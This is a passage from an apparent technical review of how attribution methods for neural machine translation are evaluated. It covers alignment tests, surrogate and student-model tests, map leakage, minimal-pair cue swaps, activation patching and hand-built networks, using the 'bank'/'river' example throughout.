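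Li and colleagues describe a real case of this kind. The Chinese word "hé" usually means "and", but in the name Zheng He it is a given name. Their Transformer translated it correctly, and erasure on the prefix identified "Zheng", which the model had already generated, as important. The manual alignment links "He" only to "hé", so a map without "Zheng" would match this alignment but omit what was probably the deciding word. This is a single example, but it has the same structure as "bank" and "river", with the cue in the prefix.

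Idioms cause a different problem. Annotators often use possible links for idioms, because they can't say which word translates which. If they link every word of "kick the bucket" to every word of "ins Gras beißen" in this way, the test accepts any map that stays inside the idiom. But it penalises a map that gives its top score to a word outside the idiom, such as a mention of an illness that rules out the literal reading.

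*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports that 5% to 9% of the target words in three test sets had no manual link to a source word, including "as a result" in one example, and that AER skips these words when it evaluates explanation methods. They must come from the wider sentence or the prefix, so they are among the words for which context matters most. The same study found that a gradient method could do better than attention on a measure based on the model's behaviour but worse on AER.

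In a language model, even tokens that matter for every word can be missing from the word alignment. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some important attention heads focus on source words, while others focus on colons and language names such as "English" in the prompt. A faithful map might need to include those tokens, but annotators would not link a word like "Ufer" to a colon.

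Training attention to match word alignments could even remove context from the model itself. Ghader and Monz suggest that this training helps with nouns but would make a model lose useful information when it translates verbs.

Manual alignments can still help test whether a method handles context if a researcher uses them only to identify and exclude the aligned word, then measures what share of the remaining attribution falls on the context cue. For "Ufer", a map with 0.55 on "bank" and 0.45 on "river" would score 100%, and one with 0.45 on "He" instead of "river" would score zero, although AER gives both maps the same score.

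## Do tests against the model's own behaviour detect neglected context?

An alignment test cannot penalise a map for leaving out "river", because annotators link "Ufer" only to "bank". Some researchers have therefore compared maps with the translation model's behaviour, for example by removing the words that a map ranks highest and measuring how much worse the translation becomes. If the model needed "river", such a test could in principle expose a map that omits it. Whether it does depends on what the researchers remove, how they score the result and what they average over.

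Suppose the model used "river" to choose "Ufer". In the "Ufer" column of one invented map, "bank" gets 1.00 and "river" gets 0. In a second invented map, "bank" gets 0.55 and "river" gets 0.45. A test that detects neglected context should give the second map the better score.

### Removing the highest-scoring words

In *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*, He, Tu and colleagues (2019) compared integrated gradients with attention, random choice and simple rules such as picking content words. For each method, they removed up to five words from each source sentence, starting with the highest-scoring one, and measured how far BLEU fell. A larger fall meant that the method had better identified the important words. Because the result might depend on how they removed a word, they tried deleting it, setting its embedding to zero, and replacing it with another word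 of the same part of speech.

In Chinese–English translation, removing five words chosen by integrated gradients lowered BLEU by over 4 points more than removing five random words, and by about one point more than removing five chosen by attention. Integrated gradients also did best when translating from English to Chinese, between English and French or Japanese, and with a recurrent network.

He and colleagues also scored each word by the BLEU lost when they removed that word alone. These erasure scores worked better than integrated gradients for removing a single word, but worse for removing two or more, possibly because of redundant cues.

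This test would hardly distinguish the two maps for "Ufer". He and colleagues wanted one score per source word for the whole sentence, so they added up each word's contributions to all the output words. "River" also has its own translation, "Flusses". If both maps give "river" a contribution of 0.90 to "Flusses", its total is 0.90 in the first map and 1.35 in the second, and they would probably remove it early in either case. BLEU would then fall because "Flusses" is missing, and the score would not show whether "Ufer" had also turned into "Bank".

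The scores also helped find source words that the model had failed to translate. Integrated gradients reached an F1 score of 0.34 at best, compared with 0.19 for erasure and 0.12 for attention. But neglecting a cue is different from failing to translate it, since a model can translate "river" correctly without using it to interpret "bank".

### Predicting the model's choice from a few words

A missing cue has a better chance of affecting the result in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*. For each target word, this 2020 study took the $k$ source words and the $k$ prefix words that an attribution method ranked highest. It then trained a second network, the surrogate, to predict the translation model's preferred word from these words alone. If the method had picked the words that mattered, the surrogate should do well. The measure is perplexity:

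$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log Q(\hat{y}_t\mid W_t)\right)$$

Here $\hat{y}_t$ is the word the translation model preferred, $W_t$ is the set of selected words and $Q$ is the surrogate's probability. A perplexity of 5 means the surrogate is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely words.

The study trained a surrogate because the translation model itself performed poorly when it received only the selected words. Its perplexity on this input ranged from 54 to over 13,000, depending on the attribution method. With a surrogate and $k=1$, the perplexities for a German–English Transformer were 5.5 for erasure, 10.7 for the gradient norm, 13.8 for attention and 119.5 for signed input × gradient. The ranking was the same in all six translation tasks.

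With $k=1$, a method can supply only one source word. For "Ufer" that should be "bank", because the surrogate could hardly predict the noun from "river" alone. Both invented maps rank "bank" first, so they would get the same score. With $k=2$, the second map would supply "bank" and "river", and the first would supply "bank" and some other word. The surrogate would then be more likely to predict "Ufer" from the second map, unless a prefix word such as "am" had already ruled out "Bank". The test can therefore penalise a map that misses a cue, but not with $k=1$, the setting used for its main results.

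When the study tried larger values of $k$, perplexity fell further, but for erasure, attention and the gradient norm the gains became smaller after $k=2$. The study concludes that these methods can explain the model with only a few words. Another possibility is that most target words need only a few words, and the exceptions are too rare to affect the average.

Another result suggests that the test favours common patterns. Erasure produced 1.62 million different combinations of selected words and predicted word, compared with 1.97 million for attention, and more of its combinations occurred repeatedly. This may be one reason for erasure's lead, according to the study. A surrogate can learn a combination that occurs often, but has little chance to learn a rare one, even if the attribution method correctly found the cue.

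Erasure and gradients also compute their scores for the word that the surrogate has to predict, so the selection itself can reveal part of the answer. If a method selected a particular comma only when the model had written "Ufer", the surrogate could learn to predict "Ufer" from the comma. Attention weights do not depend on the chosen word in this way.

### Altered attention and known cues

In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar altered the attention weights instead of the input. The model still produced 68% of the function words and 21% of the content words. For these words, quite different weights led to the same output, so the original weights were not the only possible explanation. But the experiment tested whether the output depended on the weights, not whether the weights fell on the right words, so it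 would not have penalised a map that left out a relevant context word such as "river".

In *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021), Ding and Koehn penalised saliency methods for missing cues. They used agreement tasks, in which one word determines the form of another, so they knew the cue in advance. This is close to what Ding and colleagues had recommended in 2019 as an alternative to word alignment. However, they tested language models rather than translation models, and agreement depends more often on grammar than on word meaning.

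### Student models that receive the map

In the most extensive recent tests, a trained translation model (the teacher) supplies attribution maps, and a new model (the student) receives a map along with each sentence. If a map captures how the source and the translation depend on each other, it should help the student translate.

Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer (2025), in *Quantifying the Overlap*, trained students on 200,000 sentence pairs per language pair, with Opus-MT as the teacher. They computed each map for the human translation and turned it into a one-hot map, in which the highest score in each row becomes 1 and everything else becomes 0. They then multiplied the scores in the student's encoder self-attention by this map $E$:

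$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\odot E\right)V$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A zero in the map does not block a word, because the softmax turns a score of 0 into a positive weight. In a ten-token sentence, the marked position with a score of 3 gets 69% of the weight and each of the others gets 3.4%.

These are the BLEU scores. The last row belongs to a control experiment that used no attribution method:

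| | French–English | Spanish–Italian | German–English | English–Danish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No map** | 28.79 | 29.05 | 16.85 | 13.93 |
| **Gradient saliency** | 30.02 | 29.07 | 16.74 | 15.43 |
| **Attention** | 40.00 | 36.74 | 22.41 | 38.67 |
| **Value Zeroing** | 39.95 | 38.40 | 23.69 | 26.35 |
| **Matching parts of speech** | 43.46 | 40.57 | 21.05 | 21.94 |

Attention and Value Zeroing helped a lot, and gradient saliency helped little or not at all. But this test would not distinguish the two invented maps for "Ufer", because a one-hot map keeps only the strongest link. The formula picks one target word for each source word, so "bank" would keep its link to "Ufer" and "river" its link to "Flusses". Picking one source word for each target word would give the same links. The cue would survive only if it scored higher than the aligned word or had no stronger link to another target word.

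Nourbakhsh and colleagues interpret saliency's poor result as a sign of noise. On French–English, its maps covered only 22% of the links in the attention maps, while the Value Zeroing maps agreed with the attention maps much more. The other 78% may be noise, but some of it could be context that saliency ranked above the aligned word, and the BLEU scores can't distinguish between the two.

### Soft maps from eight methods

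In 2026, Nourbakhsh and colleagues repeated the experiment with soft maps, which keep every score, so a cue with the second-highest score is no longer dropped. They used about 220,000 sentence pairs for each source language (German, French and Arabic), with English as the target. Besides the three earlier methods, they tested input × gradient, integrated gradients and three others. Of those three, layer gradient × activation applies input × gradient to the vectors in the encoder's last layer, DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a reference input, and GradientSHAP averages gradients over random baselines with added noise.

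They combined each map with the student's attention scores in four ways, by adding, multiplying, averaging or replacing. Multiplication nearly always worked best. They also ran a second version of the experiment, in which the student had to reproduce the teacher's own translation instead of the human one. This is closer to a test of faithfulness, since the target is now what the teacher actually wrote. These are the German–English BLEU scores with multiplication:

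| | Marian-MT maps, human translation | mBART maps, human translation | Marian-MT maps, teacher's translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No map** | 25.8 | 26.1 | 54.6 |
| **GradientSHAP** | 29.1 | 24.9 | 59.7 |
| **Input × gradient** | 33.7 | 28.2 | 66.5 |
| **Gradient saliency** | 33.8 | 28.4 | 66.6 |
| **DeepLIFT** | 34.2 | 28.4 | 66.3 |
| **Integrated gradients** | 35.4 | 28.8 | 67.3 |
| **Layer gradient × activation** | 37.7 | 32.2 | 70.0 |
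| **Attention** | 45.8 | 39.0 | 75.4 |
| **Value Zeroing** | 45.8 | 51.4 | 74.2 |

The methods rank in much the same order in all three columns, and the other language pairs gave similar rankings. This consistency is the best argument for the test, because a method is unlikely to do well by luck with two teachers and three source languages.

These results disagree with those of the two earlier tests, however. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation* and in the study by He and colleagues, attention did worse than the gradient method judged best in each study. With student models, attention does much better than every gradient method. The models and the details of the methods differ, but the three tests probably also reward different properties of a map.

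One comparison in the table suggests that the student test favours methods that stop at the encoder's last layer, where context mixing can hide a cue. Input × gradient and layer gradient × activation use the same formula, but the first goes back to the word embeddings and the second stops at the encoder's last layer. Layer gradient × activation scored 3 to 6 points higher in all six combinations of teacher and language pair. Attention also stops at that layer, as does Value Zeroing when applied to cross-attention, so the three best methods share this limitation.

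This doesn't prove that the test penalises methods for showing context. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that gradients become less sharp as they pass back through many layers, which would add noise to input × gradient maps. Either explanation would produce the same ranking. But the high scores of attention and Value Zeroing are clearly not evidence that these methods find cues.

More basically, a missing cue would do little harm because the student receives the entire source sentence, including "river", and its decoder can attend to that word whatever the map contains. The surrogate in the 2020 study, by contrast, had only the selected words. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues applied the attention map to four of the student's eight heads and left the other four free, the German–English score even rose slightly, from 45.8 to 47.2.

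### Leaked translations

The student also receives a map at test time, and this map depends on the translation the student is supposed to produce. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this, calling it an "oracle setting" and describing the map as a kind of memory for reconstructing the translation. They use the BLEU scores only to compare methods.

One of their examples shows how much information a map might contain. The German sentence is "Ich dachte, dass es damit beendet wäre", and the human translation is "I thought that would be the end of it". Without a map, the student wrote "I thought it was finished", which is a reasonable translation but shares few word sequences with the human one. With the Value Zeroing map from Marian-MT, it wrote "I thought this might be the end of it". The German gives no reason to choose "the end of it" over "finished", so the student's wording probably came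 closer to the human translation because the map contained information about that translation.

The way the map enters the encoder makes this plausible. A source word's row in the map has one entry for each target word, but the student's encoder self-attention compares source words with one another. In "He sat on the bank of the river", "bank" is the fifth word, and in the German translation "Ufer" is the fourth. The entry for "bank" and "Ufer" is therefore in the fifth row and fourth column, and in the encoder that position controls how much "bank" attends to the fourth English word, "the". (This ignores word pieces and special tokens.)

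This connection between "bank" and "the" makes no linguistic sense, but a network can learn to use it as a sign that the fifth source word belongs to the fourth word of the translation. The whole map then reveals the translation's word order and perhaps its length. Similarly, a score for "river" in the column for "Ufer" changes how much "river" attends to "the". It doesn't lead the student to mix "river" into the vector at "bank", although the score describes that relation. A sharp map with one clear entry per word would reveal the order best, and extra weight on a cue might make it less clear.

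Nourbakhsh and colleagues ran two control experiments. They replaced the maps with random numbers, and with matrices whose high values lie near the diagonal, as if the words of both languages came in the same order. BLEU fell in every case:

| Map | German–English | French–English | Arabic–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random** | −2.8 | −2.1 | −2.9 |
| **Near-diagonal** | −4.2 | −2.9 | −3.3 |

These controls rule out the idea that any extra matrix would help, or that a rough assumption about word order would be enough. They do not rule out leaked information, because a random matrix contains nothing about the translation and a diagonal one contains at most its length. Testing for leakage requires a map that depends on the translation but not on the teacher.

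The part-of-speech maps from 2025 fit this description. They contain a 1 wherever a source word and a target word have the same part of speech, so a program can build them from the two sentences without a translation model. On French–English they raised BLEU from 28.79 to 43.46, more than attention did. They also did best on Spanish–Italian, though not on the other two pairs. A map can evidently help the student a great deal without any information about what a teacher relied on.

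The soft attention maps raised the French–English score by up to 28.8 points with Marian-MT as the teacher and 32.6 with mBART, about twice the gain from parts of speech in the 2025 experiment. These gains are hard to compare directly because the two experiments used different data and different forms of map. The soft maps may well contain more than parts of speech, but the extra content could be further information about the translation, such as its exact word order.

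The cross-attention results suggest the same. In cross-attention, the map's rows and columns match what the student compares, so a good map should direct the decoder to the right source word. But most maps lowered the scores. On French–English with multiplication, attention was the best method in the encoder, at 55.8, but the worst in cross-attention, at 19.9, where integrated gradients came first with 31.7. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that the map misleads the student once the student's translation differs from the expected one, which would make sense if each map is tied to one particular translation.

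Leakage could affect the comparison even though all eight methods computed their maps for the same translation, because a sharp map may reveal the translation more readily than a noisy one. The ranking would then partly reflect how easily the student can recover the translation from the map. Using the teacher's own translation as the target doesn't prevent this, because the student still receives a map computed from it. In 2025, Nourbakhsh and colleagues themselves suggested having the student learn from the maps in training and work without them at test time, which would prevent the maps from revealing the test translation.

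### Concentrated maps and the Attributor

More concentrated maps (those with lower entropy) tended to help the student more. For Marian-MT, the three methods with the highest BLEU scores also had the most concentrated maps. But a concentrated map does not always help. mBART's attention maps were concentrated on the last source token, and they lowered the German–English score when Nourbakhsh and colleagues added them to the student's attention, averaged them with it, or replaced it with them. They helped only when multiplied with the student's attention.

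To understand why some maps help more than others, Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another network, the Attributor. It receives a source sentence and its translation and tries to predict the teacher's attribution map. They compared the three highest-scoring source tokens for each target token in the real map, $a_t$, with those in the predicted map, $\hat{a}_t$:

$$\text{overlap@3}(t)=\frac{|\text{Top}_3(a_t)\cap\text{Top}_3(\hat{a}_t)|}{3}$$

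Across the eight methods, the correlation between this overlap and the student's BLEU score was about 0.88 to 0.97, depending on the language pair and on how the map was combined with attention, so the student benefited most from maps that a Transformer could predict. KL divergence between the complete distributions was a poor guide to these gains. Value Zeroing had a very high divergence but still produced some of the largest gains.

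The correlation is impressive, but each calculation includes only eight methods, so two or three of them can strongly influence the result. The Attributor also predicts maps with an attention layer, which may make maps derived from attention easier for it to reproduce. A map can also be easy to predict without being faithful. The Attributor predicted mBART's attention maps most accurately of all, because the last token nearly always had the highest score.

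Leaving out the cue would not reduce a method's overlap, because the measure compares the predicted map with the method's own map, not with the model's use of the source words. The Attributor could learn to predict a method that always gives its highest scores to the aligned word, the word after it and the full stop. The overlap could then be close to 1, even if the method missed every cue. A method that correctly ranked "river" second for "Ufer" might get a lower overlap, because the Attributor would have to learn when a distant word matters.

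The measure is also limited because it counts only the top three tokens. Nourbakhsh and colleagues take their results to mean that the highest-scoring tokens carry most of the useful signal. That may be true for an average word, but the measure excludes a cue ranked fourth, even if that cue determined which of two translations the model produced.

### Averages that hide difficult words

Even a test that penalises missing cues can overlook a serious failure if difficult words are rare. Suppose that 1% of target words depend on a contextual cue and that an attribution method misses the cue every time. In the test with a surrogate, assume that this lowers the probability of the correct word from 0.9 to 0.5 in those cases. The perplexity then rises by the factor

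$$\exp\left(0.01\times\log\frac{0.9}{0.5}\right)\approx 1.006$$

A perplexity of 5.5 would rise to 5.53. The method would have missed the context for every word that needed it, but its perplexity would still be far lower than the gradient norm's 10.7.

BLEU is a little more sensitive, because it counts matching sequences of one to four words, and a single wrong word can break several of them. If missing cues led the student to mistranslate half of the difficult words, 0.5% of all words would be wrong. Matches would fall by roughly 0.5% for single words, 1% for pairs, 1.5% for sequences of three and 2% for sequences of four. BLEU uses the geometric mean of the four, so it would fall by about 1.25%, from 45.8 to 45.2, whereas the gap between attention and gradient saliency in the German–English test was 12 points.

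A method could therefore find every cue and still rank well below one that finds none, if its maps were somewhat noisier for ordinary words. Experiments by Yin and colleagues show a similar imbalance, since training a model to attend to helpful context improved its translation of pronouns far more than its BLEU score.

Neither of the two student-model studies reports results separately for ambiguous words, idioms or gendered nouns, or compares them with easier words. He and colleagues also averaged over ordinary test sentences, as did *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*. These results therefore cannot show whether a method misses more context when a translation is difficult.

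The student tests left out some kinds of context. The models translated single sentences, so the input never included a pronoun's antecedent from an earlier sentence. The maps covered only source words, which excluded cues in the target prefix, such as "am" before "Ufer". Leaving out these cues therefore could not lower a method's score.

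## How can a method's failure be told from a model that ignores context?

An attribution map may give "river" a score near zero because the method missed the word's influence or because the model ignored the word. To tell which, a researcher has to change the word and measure the effect on the translation.

### Swapping the cue

Replacing "river" with "investment" in "The bank has changed since the river project" leaves an ordinary English sentence but gives "bank" its other meaning. A German translation would then begin with "Die Bank" instead of "Das Ufer". The pair suits the test because the translations differ from the first word. No earlier German word can have settled the choice, as "am" can before "Ufer", and the model has not yet translated the cue, "river" or "investment".

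For each English sentence $x$, the researcher has the model score both openings and takes the log-odds:

$$s(x)=\log\frac{p(\text{Das Ufer}\mid x)}{p(\text{Die Bank}\mid x)}$$

The probability of an opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The effect of the swap is

$$\Delta=s(x_{\text{river}})-s(x_{\text{investment}})$$

Suppose $s$ is 2.0 with "river" and −1.0 with "investment". The change is 3.0, so the odds of "Das Ufer" are about 20 times higher with "river". If these were the only two openings, the probability of "Das Ufer" would be 88% with "river" and 27% with "investment". Log-odds are better than probabilities here because they still show changes when the model is nearly certain, as in the example of the masculine default.

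The researcher then computes an attribution map for the original sentence. It should be contrastive and explain the same quantity $s$, since a map of "Ufer" alone would also credit words that favour both translations equally. The sentence has eight words, so equal scores would give "river" a context share of 0.125. Four invented results cover the possible outcomes:

| Change in log-odds | Context share of "river" | Diagnosis |
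|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.05 | The method missed the cue |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | The model ignored the cue |
| 3.0 | 0.40 | The method reported the cue |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | The method gave false credit |

In the first case, the choice of translation depended heavily on "river", yet the map gives the word less than half an equal share. In the second, the swap changes the odds by only about a tenth, so the same map is accurate. A share of 0.40 is more than three times an equal share. That is correct if the change is 3.0, but if the change is 0.1, the map gives a large share to a word that hardly affected the model's choice. This could happen if the method tends to favour nouns, or words near the end of the sentence, regardless of how much they affect the translation.

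Real results will often fall between these values, so the researcher needs to know how much the log-odds vary for unimportant reasons. Replacing "river" with "stream" helps measure this, because "bank" keeps its meaning. If such swaps typically change the log-odds by 0.3, then a change of 3.0 is more than noise, unlike a change of 0.1. Testing several words for each sense is better than testing one, in case "investment" has an unusual effect of its own.

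The "stream" version also shows how stable the map is. Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, used swaps of this kind, such as "woman" for "nun" and "boy" for "son", and correlated the maps before and after. For gender agreement in a Transformer language model, the average correlation was 0.55 for input × gradient and about 0.76 for the smoothed version. They assumed that the model made its decision the same way after the swap. The log-odds at least partly check that assumption. If they barely move when "stream" replaces "river" but the context share jumps from 0.05 to 0.20, a single map is poor evidence of how much the model uses context.

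### Limits of the swap

Redundant cues can make a model look as if it ignored the context. In "The muddy bank has changed since the river project", swapping "river" alone may change very little because "muddy" remains, as with "fished" and "river" in the earlier sentence. Swapping both words, to give "The old bank has changed since the investment project", avoids this problem, and the resulting change can be compared with the combined attribution share of "muddy" and "river". If the change is 3.0 and the combined share is 0.05, the method missed the context. The joint swap doesn't show how to divide the credit between the two words, so it can't disprove a map that gives all of it to "muddy".

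A model may also have a default that happens to be right. If it tends to write "Ufer" anyway, replacing "river" with a neutral word such as "last" will not change the translation. Swapping towards the other sense is a stronger test, because "investment" gives the model a reason to abandon its default. But the neutral version is still useful, as "they" is for pronouns. Here are invented log-odds for two models:

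| | "river" | "last" | "investment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 4.0 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| **Model B** | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Both models output "Das Ufer" for all three sentences, so someone who looked only at the translations would conclude that the context word made no difference. Replacing "river" with "investment" produces a change of 3.0 in both models. In model A, nearly all of this change comes from "investment", and "river" adds only 0.1 to the default, so an attribution method that gave "river" a low share would be about right. In model B, "river" adds 2.0, so the same low share would be a failure of the method.

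Another objection is that an altered input may be so strange that the model's reaction to it doesn't show how it handled the original. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution*, Tang, Fomicheva and Specia (2022) took 200 sentences that a Romanian–English model had translated well and inserted a symbol for an unknown word. Translation quality dropped sharply, especially when the symbol came early in the sentence. Inserting the common Romanian word "e" did much less harm. So if a researcher masked "river" with that symbol, the translation might fail because of the symbol rather than the loss of "river". Minimal pairs, in which both sentences are fluent and differ in one word, largely avoid this problem, but they don't make the sentences equally familiar, since "investment project" is probably more common than "river project".

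The swap is also a poor test of erasure methods, because erasing "river" and replacing it are similar operations. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, show how much such a resemblance can matter. They compared methods that score the passages a language model receives with a question. AttriBoT approximates the effect of leaving out one passage at a time. For Qwen3-8B, it did best on all three main datasets when the test was to remove the top passage and measure the fall in the answer's likelihood. ContextCite fits a linear model to the effects of random removals, and it did best when the test was to predict the effects of random removals. On another dataset, where Trinh and colleagues measured whether the model still answered correctly, TracLLM usually did best. A fair test of an erasure method therefore requires an intervention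 that leaves the input words unchanged.

### Exchanging hidden states

Such an intervention changes the vectors inside the model, using a general technique called activation patching. This technique runs a network on two inputs and copies a vector from one run into the other (*Separating Tongue from Thought*, 2024). In an encoder–decoder model, it can show whether the vector at "bank" already contains the information from "river".

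The researcher runs the encoder on the sentence with "river" and saves its final vector at "bank". Then the encoder processes the sentence with "investment", and the saved vector replaces the one at "bank". The decoder now reads the vectors of a sentence about an investment project, except that "bank" comes from a sentence about a river. If $s_{\text{patched}}$ is the resulting log-odds, the proportion of the cue's effect that the exchange transfers is

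$$r=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s(x_{\text{investment}})}{s(x_{\text{river}})-s(x_{\text{investment}})}$$

With the earlier values of 2.0 and −1.0, suppose the exchange raises the log-odds from −1.0 to 1.4. Then $r$ is 2.4/3.0, or 0.8. Most of the effect of "river" passes through the position of "bank", so a high cross-attention weight on "bank" would not show that the model ignored the context.

We can compare the result with a map that traces contributions through the encoder. In the invented example with a traced share of 0.45 for "river", the part that passed through the position of "bank" was 0.36, which is also 80% of the total. Such agreement would support the tracing, and a value of $r$ near zero would count against it. The comparison is rough because the exchange measures the difference between "river" and "investment", whereas tracing estimates how much "river" contributed to a vector.

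Classifiers have found information about a noun's meaning in encoder vectors, and *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports that the vectors also contain gender information that can only have come from the context. A classifier doesn't show whether the decoder uses this information. If exchanging the vector changes the translation, the decoder used something in it.

It may be less clear which information the model used. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which studies a different kind of Transformer, warns that replacing a whole state can transfer several properties at once. This is another reason to use minimal pairs. In both sentences, "bank" is singular, is the second word, and is the subject of "has changed", so its two vectors should differ mainly in the information that came from "river" or "investment".

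Controls are necessary too, because overwriting a vector can disturb a model in ways unrelated to the vector's content. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes an experiment on 42 yes/no questions about cause and effect that a language model had answered wrongly. Replacing a hidden state with one from a random question corrected 31% of the answers, apparently because the disturbance biased the model towards "yes". For "bank", the equivalent control would be a vector from an unrelated sentence. A simple check that the program works is to copy a vector onto itself, which should change nothing.

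In a decoder-only model, exchanging the vector at "bank" would change nothing, because the cue comes later in the sentence. The researcher has to exchange vectors at "river" or at a later position, and the right position may change from layer to layer. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) used sentence pairs like "the linguist will see the student" and "the actor will see the student", each followed by "the student will be seen by the" for the model to complete. The exchange worked at the word "linguist" or "actor" in early layers and at the last token before the prediction in late layers.

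The position where an exchange works also differs between models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a study of how language models prepare a rhyme, found that in Gemma-3-27B this position moved from the last word of a line to the line break at around layer 30, whereas in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it stayed at the last word. A failed exchange at one position and layer therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored the cue.

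Researchers have already used exchanges to study word meaning and translation, but not to check attribution maps for ambiguous words. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) reports that exchanges between two contexts of an ambiguous word changed the predictions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models in both directions. The effect grew towards the later layers, which is not surprising, since little computation remains there before the output. *RomanLens* (2025) has an example that is more useful for translation. A model translating "sun" from French into Hindi receives vectors from prompts that translate "elephant" between other languages. If the exchange is made in layers 0 to 15, the model writes the Hindi word for elephant. The vectors evidently carry the meaning without the output language.

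It is not always obvious where in the translation to measure the effect. Lasnier and colleagues choose the token where the model's output distributions for the two prompts differ most. With "river" and "investment", that token would often be the translation of the cue itself, so the search would have to stop before reaching it.

### Models with known answers

Interventions estimate what a model relied on, but some researchers have built models for which they already know the answer. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of four small recurrent networks by hand. In one task, the network must decide whether a string of letters contains "a" followed at any distance by "b", or one of three similar pairs. In "acb", "a" and "b" matter together and "c" doesn't, so the task somewhat resembles interpreting an ambiguous word from a distant cue.

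Hao built two networks for this task. One counts letters and completed pairs. The other works as a state machine, remembering only its current state and the latest letter. Both give the right answer for every string. To test the attribution methods, Hao removed the highest-scoring letter, recomputed the map and repeated this until no pair was left. These are the average percentages of the string removed, so lower is better:

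| | Counting network | State machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Erasure** | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| **Gradient, summed** | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| **Input × gradient** | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| **Integrated gradients** | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| **Layer-wise relevance propagation** | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| **Random order** | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| **Best possible** | 42.7 | 42.7 |

(Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer.)

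Integrated gradients performed almost as well as possible on the counting network but barely better than chance on the state machine, although both solve the same task perfectly. As Hao points out, nobody knows which kind of computation a trained network performs, so a user can't tell which column applies. The poor result for summed gradients is less general than it looks. In another of Hao's tasks, the gradient's components cancelled exactly when added up, and using the gradient's length instead of the sum would have avoided this.

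Redundancy caused misses here as well. In "aacb", erasure and input × gradient gave both copies of "a" a score of zero in the counting network, because either copy is enough. Hao's version of erasure replaces a letter with zeros, an unnatural input that resets the state-machine network to its initial state. When the "c" in "aacb" is erased, the network loses its record of both copies of "a", so the output changes and "c" gets credit it doesn't deserve. Replacing "c" with any other letter would leave the output the same, correctly showing that "c" is irrelevant.

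Hand-built networks are very unlike trained ones. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) instead trained ordinary models on film reviews and online comments, to which they had added artificial tokens that determined the label. These models scored almost 100% on new texts containing the tokens, while models trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, which is chance. This shows that the first group had learned to use the tokens, and that nothing else in those texts revealed the label.

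In the simplest version, one token determines the label. In another, that token counts only if a second, contextual token is also present. The comparison is useful because the second version requires context and the first does not. The figures are the proportions of the planted tokens that each method ranked at the top, for short reviews (SST2), long reviews (IMDB) and comments (Toxicity):

| | SST2, one token | SST2, with context | IMDB, one token | IMDB, with context | Toxicity, one token | Toxicity, with context |
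|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LSTM, input × gradient** | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| **LSTM, gradient norm** | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| **BERT, input × gradient** | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| **BERT, gradient norm** | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| **BERT, LIME** | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.59 |

(LIME fits a linear model to the effects of masking random groups of words.)

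Several methods that reliably found a single token did much worse when the label depended on two. A method that always found one of the two tokens and missed the other would have a precision of 0.50. For the comments, finding both tokens in the LSTM meant going down the gradient norm's ranking to the 26th token on average. This is the closest any of these tests comes to showing a method that credits "bank" and overlooks "river". But the gradient norm found both tokens in BERT almost every time, so not every method fails when the label depends on context.

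These results may not carry over to translation. A classifier chooses once between two labels, while a translation model chooses among thousands of tokens at every step and also takes its own earlier output as input. The planted tokens had no other function and always determined the label, whereas "river" has its own translation and may be only one of several weak cues. The better of the two gradient methods differed between LSTM and BERT, and the order could change again for an encoder–decoder Transformer. Bastings and colleagues also ran each experiment only once.

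Ding and Koehn's test is closer to translation because the model predicts text. It compares the highest score among the words that agree with the model's choice with the highest among those that don't. Ding and Koehn also trained a four-layer Transformer to imitate a 16-layer one and correlated the two models' attribution maps. The average correlations were 0.57 to 0.69 for smoothed gradients but only 0.10 to 0.29 for input × gradient. The smaller model may work differently, so a low correlation doesn't necessarily mean the method failed, but they advise testing a method on the exact model one wants to explain.

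### Hallucinated translations

Hallucinated translations are natural cases in which a model's reliance on the source ought to be weak, because they are fluent but have little or nothing to do with the source sentence. For example, one model translated a Romanian sentence about a journalist who founded a periodical in 1996 into an English clause about an article of an EU directive. A faithful attribution map of that output should show that the source had little influence, or at least no clear link between the English words and the Romanian ones.

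Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, adapted LRP to measure this influence. Their scores for the source words $x_i$ and the previously written target words $y_j$ always add up to the same total at each step $t$:

$$\sum_i R_t(x_i)+\sum_{j<t}R_t(y_j)=1$$

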